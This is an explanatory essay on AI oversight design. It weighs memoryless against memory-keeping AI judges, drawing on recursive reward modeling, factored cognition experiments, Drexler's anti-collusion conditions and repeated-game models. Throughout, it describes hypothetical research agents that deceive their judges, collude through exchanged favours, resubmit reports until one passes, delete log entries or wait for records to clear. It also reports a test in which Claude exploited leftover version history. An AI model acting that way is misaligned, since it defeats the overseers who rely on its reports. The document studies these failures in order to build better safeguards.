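# Should AI evaluators remember? Memoryless judges as a safeguard and as a loss of information

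## What a memoryless evaluator is and why people disagree about it

A memoryless, or stateless, evaluator is an AI system that grades, approves or monitors another AI system's work and keeps no information from one judgment to the next. Such evaluators matter to AI oversight, the effort to keep people in control of AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult to check by hand. Some people favor memoryless judges because earlier interactions can't bias them against the system they grade or gradually make them too lenient. Others think working without memory discards evidence, because some deceptions look harmless in any single piece of work and can be detected only by comparing many.

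Suppose a company uses an AI research agent to design and run experiments over many months. Every Friday the agent files a report on the week's runs, their results and its plans. A second AI system, called the judge or evaluator, reads the report and either approves it or sends it back. The research agent is the evaluated system. Should the judge that reads the thirtieth report know anything about the previous twenty-nine?

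### Why AI systems judge other AI systems

Developers use AI evaluators mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a long search for something cheaper than human graders, who also often disagree with one another. Developers first turned to automatic metrics, which might count the word sequences that a machine translation shares with a reference translation. Such metrics are fast and repeatable, but they do badly on open-ended work such as a research report. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can follow a written marking scheme instead, and a developer can apply the same scheme to any number of outputs. Developers now use the verdicts to compare models, select training data and provide the reward signal in training, so a judge's mistakes can affect how the next model behaves.

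Scientific publishing faces the same pressure. In *Ignore the Writing*, a proposal about peer review, Kostakos (2026) predicts that AI systems will end up reviewing papers that AI systems wrote, because they produce text faster than people can read it. But a company with a hundred research agents would already have a hundred reports to read every week.

The idea of stacking such judges in layers is older than the current systems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) starts with a person giving feedback on an agent's behaviour. A second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback what the person wants, and the agent trains to score well with the reward model. This stops working once the person can no longer tell good work from bad. The paper's solution, recursive reward modeling, uses earlier agents to help the person evaluate later ones.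 In step 1, a person trains an agent A₁ with unaided feedback. In step k, the previous agent, Aₖ₋₁, helps the person evaluate the work of the next one, Aₖ, for instance by summarising it or by solving a sub-problem the person has chosen. One of the paper's examples resembles the Friday reports. To train an agent that runs experiments and writes a paper, a person trains another agent to review whether the experiments were sound and whether the paper reflects the results.

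The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production, so that each helper has a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps to judge. The person does a smaller share of the work with each added layer of helpers. Leike and colleagues compare the result to a company in which every manager only has to evaluate the people directly below them. This analogy assumes that evaluators remember earlier work, as human managers do.

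They left open whether mistakes in one layer grow in the next. They also warned that when an evaluation is split into parts, the parts must together cover everything, because the agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. A company that splits oversight of its research agent by week neglects whatever connects the weeks, unless it assigns someone to check those connections.

### What counts as memory

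An episode is one piece of work, from its first input to its last output. When it ends, the system clears the context (the text a model can read while it works). For the judge, an episode begins when a Friday report arrives and ends with the verdict.

In software terms, a memoryless evaluator is ordinary. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the documentation for programmers who send requests to the company's Claude models, describes the interface as stateless by default, so a programmer who wants to continue a conversation sends the whole history again with every request. An optional beta feature stores the conversation on Anthropic's side, but a stored thread expires five minutes after its last request, so a developer has to build any memory that lasts from one week to the next.

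You and colleagues write a simple judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the item under judgment, C is the context supplied with it and ŷ is the verdict. Their notation extends easily to a series of reports x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. A stateless evaluator computes

ŷₜ = J(xₜ, C),

with the same instructions C every week. An evaluator with cross-episode memory computes

ŷₜ = J(xₜ, C, Mₜ₋₁),

where Mₜ₋₁ is whatever it can read from weeks 1 to t − 1. In the first formula the date makes no difference: apart from the random variation in a model's output, the same report gets the same verdict in March as in November. Both the hopes and the worries about memoryless judges come from this property. It does not require a passive judge. A stateless judge may open the agent's files and rerun an experiment before it decides, provided that it starts the following Friday without those findings.

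People use "memory" for several things, and the dispute concerns only some of them. Context within one episode is uncontroversial, since a judge on page 30 of a report needs to know what was on page 3. But the length of an episode is a design choice. If the company asks for one verdict a quarter and hands over thirteen reports at once, the judge can compare them all and still keep no memory from one quarter to the next.

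Cross-episode memory is information from earlier episodes that the evaluator can read when it judges a new one. It might be a file of notes, with an entry such as "the sample sizes in week 4 were wrong, check them again". The effect of this memory depends heavily on who can write to the file.

An external record is a log of conduct or verdicts kept outside the evaluator, where other processes can read it. The company can archive every report and verdict while its judge stays stateless. If someone pastes the archive into the judge's instructions, it becomes cross-episode memory.

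A model's weights are the numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds. Every copy of a model has the same weights, and clearing the context does not change them. This matters because the judge and the research agent may be the same model, which Leike and colleagues explicitly allowed for. It also means that many fresh calls to a model do not provide many independent opinions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from Nature-family journals and found an overlap of 20.9% between AI reviewers and 3.4% between human reviewers, where overlap meant making the same criticism of the same part of a paper. The likely cause is similar training, which clearing the context does not undo.

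### The two arguments

The argument against memory is that the evaluated system can exploit what a judge remembers. Cultivation, the gradual winning of an evaluator's favour over repeated dealings, works only if effort in week 3 still affects verdicts in week 30, and with a stateless judge it does not. A judge with no access to an old dispute also cannot mark the agent down for it. Collusion, in which judge and agent cooperate against the people they serve, becomes harder too, because a bargain such as "pass this report now and I will pass yours later" depends on someone remembering the first favour when the second is due. Eric Drexler makes a related claim in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that people can readily avoid collusion among question-answering AI systems. Researchers have run experiments on judges that know of past dealings or can see their own earlier verdicts.

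The argument for memory is that some misconduct shows up only across several episodes. The research agent may report in week 5 that a method failed and in week 19 that it has always worked, and each report may be coherent by itself. It may loosen its standard for a "successful" run a little every week, so that no single change seems worth objecting to, even though the total change is large. Or it may repeat a small deception, such as blaming a hardware fault whenever a result is inconvenient, which looks like bad luck if seen only once. A stateless judge sees each report in isolation, so it can approve every report in a long series that nobody would approve as a whole.

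An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an honest agent reports a hardware fault in 10% of weeks and a dishonest agent reports one in 50%. Weeks are independent, and one agent in a hundred is dishonest. After a single report with a fault, the probability of dishonesty is about 5%, which is too low to justify a rejection. After twelve reports, six of them with a fault, it is about 82%, because each week with a fault multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 5 and each week without one multiplies them by 5/9, for a combined factor of about 460. A better stateless judge would not close this gap, because the single report it reads does not contain the record of the other weeks.

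Some evidence of the effect comes from a related problem, in which human users split a harmful project across many innocent-looking sessions. In *Magnet* (2026), a detector that read one session at a time missed more than half of the attacks. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), a monitor that read across conversations caught 85.0%, compared with 68.3% for a standard monitor. An AI system that deceives its own judge may behave differently from these users, so the figures only make the argument more plausible.

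The argument against memory also doesn't cover cases where the judge forgets and the agent does not. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a bad report 5% of the time and its errors are independent. An agent that can submit the report twenty times then has a 64% chance of getting it through, because the judge has no record of the earlier refusals. Training can produce a similar result without any resubmission. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which an agent learned to play Atari games using a frozen reward model. Its score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. The remedy they discuss is to keep giving the reward model fresh human feedback during training, which stores what it learns from the past in its weights rather than in notes about a particular agent.

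A common way to reconcile the two sides is to keep the judge memoryless and have the organisation keep the records. Each report gets a fresh call, the company logs the verdicts, and people look for patterns in the log. In principle, this answers the objection about lost evidence. But someone has to read the log, and if there are too many reports for people to read, there may soon be too many log entries as well. If the company gives that job to another AI system, that system can see past verdicts, so the worries about grudges and favour apply to it too, though perhaps less strongly if it never deals with the research agent directly. Anthropic's hierarchical summaries are one attempt at such a design.

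### How developers build judges now

Most judges in the research literature remember little. The survey by You and colleagues covers judges that run their own checks before deciding, by searching the web, running code or consulting other models, and finds that most keep only a short buffer within a run. A fact-checking judge, for example, keeps its queries and the evidence they returned until it reaches a verdict. Few systems reuse experience across cases. One exception collects the cases on which the audited model did badly and uses them to choose later tests, which makes it fairly close to a judge that remembers which model it is evaluating.

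The first version of the survey, from January 2026, was more optimistic. In it, You and colleagues listed persistent memory among the abilities that set the new judges apart, and described several systems that store information across interactions. However, those systems store the preferences of the user for whom they judge. A judge with this kind of memory can lack any information about the track record of the agent that wrote a report, even if it has stored exactly how its user likes reports to look.

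People usually keep judges stateless for reasons, such as cost, that have little to do with grudges or favours. By the end of a year, a judge that rereads all earlier reports along with each new one will have read 1,378 reports, while a stateless judge will have read 52. Using summaries would cost less but lose whatever they leave out. You et al. count memory access among the expenses of the newer judges and add that memory can carry a mistake from one case to the next.

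Reproducibility is another reason to use memoryless evaluators. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers who test AI systems, advises starting every trial from a clean environment, because leftovers from earlier runs can make several trials fail for the same irrelevant reason. They can also inflate scores. In some internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by previous trials. For grading, the guide suggests a separate, isolated judge for each dimension of quality. This advice is meant to keep measurements clean, though it also produces the sort of judge that opponents of memory want. A developer who follows it only for clean measurement has no particular reason to keep such a judge once memory becomes easy to add or useful.

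Commercial products have begun to give evaluators memory. GitHub (2026) described a system for Copilot, its AI programming assistant, in which an agent that writes code and a reviewer that comments on proposed changes share notes about each code repository. When a session starts, the system puts the most recent notes into the prompt. GitHub's own tests found that memory raised the reviewer's precision (the share of its comments that are right) by 3% and its recall (the share of real problems it finds) by 4%. Developers' feedback on the reviewer's comments was 77% positive with memory and 75% without. The gains were modest, but GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) announced in March that individual subscribers on both plans would have the feature unless they opted out. Notes expire after 28 days, and a repository's owner can inspect and delete them.

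GitHub says it worried most about outdated, wrong or maliciously planted notes. Every note therefore cites specific lines of code, and an agent has to check those lines before relying on the note. When GitHub planted false notes as a test, the agents consistently caught and corrected them. But those notes contradicted the code, so checking the code could expose them. An accurate note can still serve its author, for instance by pointing the reviewer to places where the team has let untested changes through. The store also holds facts about the code but no history of the coding agent's behavior, so the agent can use it to influence the reviewer, while the reviewer gets little help from it in noticing a repeated small deception.

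## Factored cognition: overseers who forget between tasks

Factored cognition means breaking a piece of thinking into many small tasks for workers who mostly don't know what the whole is for. Researchers studied how much a group can achieve this way when every member forgets each task after finishing it. The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was at OpenAI when he and two colleagues published a training method based on it in 2018. The research organisation Ought, which called the idea factored cognition, then tried out parts of it with human participants.

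### How the scheme works

In 2016, Christiano described a thought experiment in which a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as a precise way to say what a person would conclude with unlimited help. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a more practical version. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question but can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each of whom also has 15 minutes. If every copy has 100 assistants of her own, the next level adds 10,000 workers.

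*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, which turns factored cognition into a way of training AI. An overseer (this literature's word for an evaluator) tackles a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model, which answer sub-questions. A new model is then trained to give the group's answers directly, without the slow process of working them out together, and it becomes the helper in the next round. Without this retraining, the number of helpers needed would grow exponentially with the number of rounds. The method resembles the recursive reward modeling of Leike and colleagues, except that the training signal comes from the group's combined answers instead of a separate reward function. Christiano and colleagues reported that it worked on algorithmic problems, which are much easier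 to split up than a research report.

In Ought's design, each worker gets a question, a scratchpad and a budget for sub-questions. Someone else answers each sub-question in a separate workspace. Workers share long documents as pointers, which they can pass on without opening the documents. A worker knows nothing about the rest of the job beyond her question and the answers she gets back, and she carries no information into her next task.

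Take the research agent whose weekly reports a company wants to check. In week 30 it claims that a new training method raised accuracy from 81% to 84%. The worker at the top receives the question "Does the evidence support this claim?" with pointers to the report and the logs. She splits it into parts:

- A: Do the accuracy figures in the report match the logs?
- B: Did the two sets of runs differ in anything apart from the method?
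- C: Is a gap of three points larger than the usual variation between runs?

No one reads the full report, and the worker who receives B doesn't know what the agent claimed. He splits his question again, asking one person to list the settings in the first log, another to list those in the second, and a third to compare the two lists. The third person finds that the new method's runs lasted 14 hours and the old method's lasted 10. B's worker reports back, "yes, the second set trained 40% longer". The top worker also gets a yes for A and C, but she rejects the claim because the extra training time could explain the whole improvement.

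The same workers could also find a pattern across weeks. If the top worker asks how many of the last thirty reports blame a hardware fault, thirty people can each read one report and another can add up the answers. No worker needs to remember anything, but someone has to think of the question. Contradictions between reports are harder to find than repeated excuses, because thirty reports make 435 pairs and a worker comparing two of them needs some idea of which statements to compare.

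### Why keep each worker's view small

One reason to have overseers forget between tasks is that small, isolated tasks make their thinking visible. Ought wanted to train models on recorded human deliberation, and the only concrete way it knew to get such records was to have people reason in explicit steps within narrow contexts. If a worker brings impressions from earlier tasks, the record leaves out some of what shaped her answer, so a model can't learn that part from the record and an inspector can't check it.

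Christiano's other reason, set out in *Universality and security amplification*, was security. He defines an attack as any sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that might convince a worker to sabotage the group. Adding workers helps against random lapses, since many people are unlikely to lapse at once, but it doesn't help against an attack, because copies of the same person who read the same argument will all fall for it. Christiano's solution is to restrict what any one copy reads.

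He defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person who picks questions at random would come up with Q. Questions that people would rarely pick are complex in this sense. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack, and k₀ the complexity of the basic questions that workers can't usefully split any further. Suppose that k_A is greater than k₀ and that workers can always split a question above k₀ into strictly simpler ones. The group can then keep splitting until no worker has to read anything complex enough to be an attack.

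A part can be simpler than the whole, in this sense, because many larger questions lead to it, so a random picker is more likely to reach it. Christiano's example is the sub-question "when did [a] happen?", which could come up while someone is working out whether an event helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. The protection comes directly from the loss of context, so the argument fails if the sub-question reveals the question it came from. Christiano calculates that if each question has 16 sub-questions, each sub-question must discard about 5 bits of information about its parent.

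Small questions also allow testing. Christiano estimates that one person could generate about 200,000 test questions a year, and that some deliberate searching would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. A team of ten could therefore test the equivalent of 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ questions contained no attack, fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and unsure about the range in between. These are one researcher's intuitions about a careful human reader, and he says that his definition of complexity can't be the right one.

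In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders works out that the range from 10⁸ to 10³⁰ corresponds to roughly 10 to 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image. He calls an overseer who sees this little low-bandwidth. A high-bandwidth overseer can read whatever fits into the available time, between 15 minutes and a day. If a manipulative text corrupts one high-bandwidth overseer, the corruption can spread to others through the answers they exchange.

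By this standard, a memoryless AI judge that reads a whole weekly report is a high-bandwidth overseer. Clearing its context stops the agent from persuading it gradually over many reports, but the judge still reads in full any persuasive passage in a single report. Christiano's security argument depends on the overseer reading little at once, so it lends little support to the stateless judges that developers use now.

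Limiting each worker to a small view still leaves a gap in the argument. Christiano gives the example of a group that first asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Each worker may answer in good faith, yet together they have optimised for a rough model of the user's values, which could lead to actions the user would have refused. Avoiding this requires understanding which combinations of harmless questions are dangerous, which Christiano considered an open theoretical problem.

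### What gets lost

Some skills are lost when a task is split into small pieces. Wei Dai, a frequent online critic of the scheme, gave the example of translation. A good translator has absorbed thousands of sentences and can't write out everything she learned from them. She can use that knowledge when she sees a whole sentence, but a group can't use it if no member is allowed to see one. Christiano accepts this and expects translation quality to fall. After enough rounds, he says, the group may know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer".

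He hopes that many such overseers could still work out how to use outside expertise safely, and that the agent they train could store what it learns. The agent would then have as much memory as it needs, even though its overseers have none. This may be acceptable if training makes the agent trustworthy, but it is less reassuring for a company that is checking an agent because it doesn't trust it yet.

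Saunders thinks the drawback is more serious than it first appears. If an overseer can receive only a limited set of inputs, a table of the human's responses to each one could replace the human. People would then have to work out explicitly how to reason about hard subjects, including philosophical ones, before the system could learn to do so from them. Working this through made him more nervous about the approach, though he remained somewhat optimistic that more research would clarify it.

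Christiano replies that more can be split than people expect. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about an image that the judge can't see. One debater might say that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, and defend this with a claim about the angle between two lines, and so on until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are very thin evidence, and the game supplies a debater who has seen the whole image and knows where to point. But someone reading thirty weekly reports may feel that the agent's standards have slipped before she can point to a particular sentence. To pass that suspicion on as a sub-question, she would already have to know what was wrong.

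### The relay experiment

Ought was already building Mosaic, a web app for splitting questions into trees, when it started a second project, Relay, to see which strategies people would come up with if the software didn't require a tree (Ought, 2018). Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans later described the experiment in *Solving math problems by relay*.

From September to November 2018, programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that need both an insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes. The next player, who had seen none of the earlier work, then took over the code and a shared document of notes. A chain ended when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them, and solved four.

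Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each, so they seemed to do far worse. But effort was uneven, with only 25 problems having chains of more than five people, and nobody tested a matched group of solo programmers. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient, and thought that practice might help.

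The individual chains are more informative than the success rate. The longest had 41 players and failed, probably because of a one-line bug that mishandled the first digit of a number. The bug was still there at the end of the chain, after almost seven hours of combined work. Ten minutes was too little time to both understand a large program and search it for mistakes, so later players built on code they couldn't properly check.

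Notes also took time to read and maintain. A participant recalled that some problems came with a ten-page document of earlier attempts and no clear next step, and that reading it could use up the entire ten minutes. Players made the most progress when the previous player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. They began labelling their contributions so that others could skip parts, and some spent whole turns cleaning up the document. Notes can therefore replace some memory, but only if someone does the extra work of deciding what the next person needs. Human auditors face the same problem when they hand over their files.

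These results transfer only partly to AI judges. A language model can read ten pages in seconds, so the time pressure that ruined many turns would mostly disappear. The model would still lack anything its predecessor hadn't written down, and it could still inherit a mistake. The experiment also involved no deception. All the players wanted to solve the problem, and they could see from an automatic check whether they had. A judge of a deceptive agent may never get such a check, and an agent that can write to the notes can plant something more harmful than an accidental bug.

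### Judging an argument one step at a time

A later experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), came closer to oversight. It tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and argued for the claim either way, using sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the whole review, added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold. The group accepted a claim only if every step passed.

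Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. Ought chose the cut-off for acceptance after seeing the data, which may make the group look more reliable than it was. At another setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. Two levels weren't clearly better than one, which matters because the scheme depends on being able to add levels.

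Judges sometimes erred because they saw only short quotations from a review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations mentioned "kids" and "brats", which the reviewer had meant as insults to immature adults. This was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation. Ought examined nine false claims that judges had accepted and found that in eight cases they had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. The opposing expert often knew about the problem but could answer only with quotations, which can't show that something is absent.

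The judges saw little, but they relied on the opposing expert, who had seen everything and could choose what to show them. For the weekly reports, the equivalent would be a critic that has read all thirty, so the system would still need a member with memory. The isolation was also imperfect, since many participants judged several steps of the same argument. Ought asked them whether other steps had influenced their judgments and excluded the judgments they said were affected.

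### What became of the programme

Ought didn't continue the relay experiment and later moved from human participants to language models. In September 2022 it released a programming library for combining many small model calls, with a tutorial on factored cognition. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought was asked on a forum who was still researching the idea, apart from its use in Ought's research assistant Elicit. In an undated reply in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, he named Sam Bowman at New York University and Alex Gray at OpenAI as people interested in working on it.

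The broader plan of using AI to oversee AI has lasted better than the tiny workspaces. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a plan to use AI to oversee sufficiently powerful systems, because human overseers alone won't be enough. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the main oversight techniques and models chains in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones. In its numerical examples, oversight succeeded less than 52% of the time when the supervised system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, where the Elo scale comes from, a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. The result concerns the gap in ability between overseer and system, and doesn't compare overseers who see small pieces with overseers who see or remember the whole. It therefore can't settle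 whether Christiano's protection is worth the lost knowledge.

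## Drexler's proposal to prevent collusion, and what repeated dealings allow

Christiano limited what an overseer reads to prevent anyone from manipulating it. Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for his early work on nanotechnology, worried more about overseers that willingly cooperate with the systems they check. He argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people can get trustworthy work from several AI systems without trusting any of them, as long as designers keep the systems' roles, histories and communication separate. He first published the argument in a 2019 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later revised it. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

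### Drexler's conditions

Drexler was answering a common worry that several very capable AI systems would collude against people, which would make it pointless to have one of them check another. He grants that each system might lie to pursue its own goals, and asks when collusion would be a losing strategy even for a completely self-interested system. He mostly considers question-answering systems and assumes that people can control what information each one receives.

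His conditions come in six pairs. The last column adds how each pair relates to memory.

| | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | Connection with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many | None |
| Effect of one refusal | The scheme survives it | The scheme fails | None |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposing goals | Shared memories make systems more alike |
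| Communication | Any two systems can exchange information | Information flows through few channels | Notes from one episode are messages to the next |
| Decisions | Repeated, with visible actions | One-off, with few visible actions | Direct |
| Shared knowledge | Every system knows these circumstances | Systems lack this knowledge | Memory is one way to acquire it |

Drexler added the separate pair for communication after the 2019 list. Only the row on decisions is directly about memory. Drexler thinks ordinary engineering already favours one-off decisions, because developers who want stable results apply a fixed model to one problem after another, and the model makes each decision without access to the history. This describes a stateless judge. But a model with fixed weights can still read notes from earlier episodes, as GitHub's reviewer does, so a developer who wants decisions made without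 the history also has to keep such notes out of the context.

The company with the weekly reports meets few of Drexler's conditions. It has one agent and one judge, the smallest group that can collude. If they are copies of the same model, they are very similar. The report also gives the agent a way to communicate with the judge. Clearing the judge's memory improves the table's row on decisions but leaves most of the table unchanged. Drexler's proposal would also require several different critics, any one of which could stop a bad report.

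Using more critics makes a deception less likely to go unchallenged, but it also produces more false objections. In an invented example, each of five critics has a 20% chance of going along with a deception. All five will go along with it 0.03% of the time, but only if those chances are independent. If each critic also wrongly objects to 5% of honest reports, again independently, 23% of honest reports will draw at least one objection that someone has to look into.

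Drexler claims only that designers can prevent collusion, which could be true even if many actual systems fail to prevent it. His argument is qualitative, and he doesn't rank the conditions or estimate how much protection remains when a designer meets only four of the six.

Drexler also describes a larger arrangement he calls an agency architecture. AI systems compete to propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other AI systems, specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and further systems monitor budgets and milestones and report to people. The monitors need some history, because checking whether a project is over budget requires knowing what it has already spent. So history-blind decisions may suit a system that answers separate questions, but a long project still needs records.

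### How favours depend on memory

Drexler draws on elementary game theory but doesn't write out a game. The relevant one is a repeated game, in which the same two parties meet many times and each can respond to what the other did before.

Suppose the company asks the research agent to rate its judge every week, and uses the ratings to decide which judge to keep. Each can now do the other a favour. The judge can pass a weak report, and the agent can give the judge a higher rating than it deserves. The giver of a favour loses c, perhaps because a spot check might expose it, and the receiver gains a larger amount b. If they deal only once, each does best by accepting the other's favour and giving none.

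With repeated dealings, each can follow the rule "keep giving favours until the other stops, then never give another". Let δ be the weight that each puts on next week compared with this week. It is a number between 0 and 1 that combines how much a party cares about the future with the chance that the dealings will continue. Exchanging favours forever is worth b − c this week, δ(b − c) next week and so on, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − δ). Accepting one favour without returning it is worth b, followed by nothing. The exchange therefore holds if

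(b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the weight δ on next week must be at least 1/3. At δ = 1/2, continuing is worth 4, compared with 3 for cheating.

A stateless judge prevents the exchange because its verdict this week can't depend on last week's rating. Even an agent that remembers everything gains nothing by rating the judge well, so the judge has no reason to be lenient in the hope of a good rating.

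The company could instead keep judges that remember and choose one at random from a pool every week, but the pool would have to be large. If the weekly weight is 0.9 and the pool has N judges, the weight that an agent and a particular judge put on their next meeting is 9/(N + 9). With ten judges this is 0.47, which is still above the 1/3 needed to sustain the exchange. To end it, the company would need at least 19 judges that don't share notes, whereas making a single judge stateless would have the same effect.

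An agent can still strike a bargain with a memoryless judge in two ways. The bargain can take place within one episode, for instance if the agent submits its rating together with the report, so that the judge sees the favour while it decides. The agent can also tell the judge about past dealings, by writing "you passed my last report and I gave you full marks". The judge can't check this claim but may believe it, and researchers have measured how judges behave when someone tells them about past dealings. Drexler's assumption that people control each system's inputs rules out both possibilities, but in practice the company has to enforce that control, perhaps by accepting reports only in a fixed format with no room for remarks to the judge.

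### How deterrence depends on memory

Memory also makes it possible to punish deception after the fact. Suppose the agent gains g from a deception that the company discovers only after the episode has ended. If the company keeps a record, it can withdraw trust, for example by no longer letting the agent start experiments without approval. If that trust is worth v a week to the agent, the loss from next week onwards is δv + δ²v + …, or δv/(1 − δ). An agent that weighs up the consequences will refrain if

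δv/(1 − δ) ≥ g.

With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, the threat deters any deception worth up to 9. If the company discovers only half the deceptions, the limit falls to 4.5. Without a record, a later discovery does not affect the agent, so only the risk of detection within the episode can deter it.

Memory therefore supports both collusion and deterrence, but they can require different amounts of patience. The deterrence condition is equivalent to δ ≥ g/(g + v), so with v = 1, deterring a deception worth 4 requires a δ of at least 0.8. The exchange of favours in the earlier example required only 1/3. If an agent's δ is between these values, giving the judge a memory makes collusion possible without deterring the deception. For a deception worth 0.25, deterrence requires only 0.2, so the order is reversed, and neither effect is larger in general.

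Returning favours and deterring deception also require different parties to have the information. The judge has to know about a favour to return it. To deter deception, whoever decides on the agent's permissions has to know about it, and this could be a manager who reads a log the judge never sees.

Deterrence also requires an agent that cares about later episodes. Many AI agents start each task in a fresh context, and nothing guarantees that an agent in one episode gives any weight to what happens in the next. If it gives none (δ = 0), future favours can't tempt it and future losses can't deter it. A record is still useful because it provides evidence across many reports. The company can use that evidence to retrain or replace a bad agent, even if the agent doesn't care about being replaced.

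An agent with long-term goals may behave well for months because it values the trust it has, and then deceive once the gain exceeds everything it could lose. In the example, the agent would still gain overall from a deception worth 10, even if the record were perfect and permanent. The threat of losing trust is least effective against the highest-stakes deceptions, particularly if success would put the agent beyond the company's reach. The company needs to detect those deceptions before it accepts the work.

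### Short, fading and edited records

A company may keep a record but show the judge only part of it, such as the last few reports. If trust returns after K weeks, the loss that deters the agent shrinks to

δv(1 − δᴷ)/(1 − δ).

GitHub keeps its notes for four weeks. With δ = 0.9 and v = 1, a record of that length deters deceptions worth up to 3.1. A twelve-week record deters deceptions worth up to 6.5, and a permanent record deters those worth up to 9. Under the twelve-week rule, an agent that could gain 7 from a deception would do best to deceive, wait until its record was clean, and deceive again.

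*Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies this kind of market, in which a long-lived player, such as a business, deals with a series of newcomers who see only its last few periods of play. If the business cheats someone, customers who can still see the incident know that it is opportunistic. They gradually trust it more anyway, because a business that has almost cleaned up its record has a good reason not to spoil it. Once the record is clean, the next customer can't distinguish the business from an honest one and is the best target for cheating. Liu and Skrzypacz call the rise in trust a "reputation bubble", and the informed customers benefit from it at the expense of their uninformed successors.

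The same thing could happen to a judge that reads the last twelve reports. If the agent deceived the judge in week 1, the judge can still see this in week 11, but its task is to judge only that week's report. That report is probably honest, because the agent is waiting for its record to clear, so the judge is right to approve it. By week 14, the judge sees no trace of the deception. The company has lost its warning about the agent, even though every verdict in between may have been correct. Unlike customers, who look after themselves, the judges all work for the same company, which could instruct them to leave a permanent note about any deception they find, even when the current report is fine.

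The result also depends on what readers believe about the agent. Liu and Skrzypacz found in an earlier working paper, *Limited Records and Reputation*, that when records are limited, behaviour differs strikingly depending on whether everyone knows the long-lived player's type. A clean record is valuable to a dishonest agent because an honest agent might have the same record. If the company already knew that the agent was dishonest, it would have little reason to be reassured by a clean quarter.

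Records can also fade without a fixed cut-off. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a doctoral thesis, models readers who sample past periods at random and are less likely to see older ones. If the fading is fast enough, the long-lived player acts as though the future didn't matter, and the thesis describes this threshold as fairly lax. A judge that searches an archive and mostly retrieves recent entries may create similar incentives. If the chance of finding an entry is one half after a week and halves again every week, and the agent loses trust only when the judge finds the entry, then the largest deception that the record deters falls from 9 to about 0.8, even if the archive is complete.

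Adding more history to a summary can also weaken deterrence, because it can make the judge less inclined to act on any one entry. A judge that sees "one deception in the last 4 reports" has good reason to suspect this week's report. If it sees "one deception in the last 50", it may estimate the risk at 2% and approve the report, so the agent loses almost nothing by that deception. A fixed penalty for each deception, which the judge can't waive even when the agent's average is good, would avoid this.

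Deletion is a more basic problem. Economists have modelled firms that can erase reviews without customers seeing how many are missing, and found that a reputation may then be worth very little to a patient firm. Customers can't tell a new firm with a short record from an old one that has removed its failures. If the research agent can delete entries from its own log, the judge can't tell a short log from one with the failures removed. The company can fix this fairly easily by numbering the entries and keeping the log where the agent can't write to it.

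The company could also keep bad entries for longer than good ones, as some economic work on credit registers recommends for reasons to do with lending. This would also work for the research agent, because the judge must remember deceptions to deter them, but the agent can slowly win the judge over only if it remembers pleasant dealings. A judge that could read only about confirmed deceptions would have no favours to return, though it could still treat the agent too harshly because of an old offence.

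### Copies that agree without memory or messages

The main objection to relying on stateless judges is that copies of one model will often reason the same way, so they may not need memory or messages to cooperate. If the research agent and its judge are copies, they may independently arrive at the same lenient standard every week, no matter how often the company clears the context.

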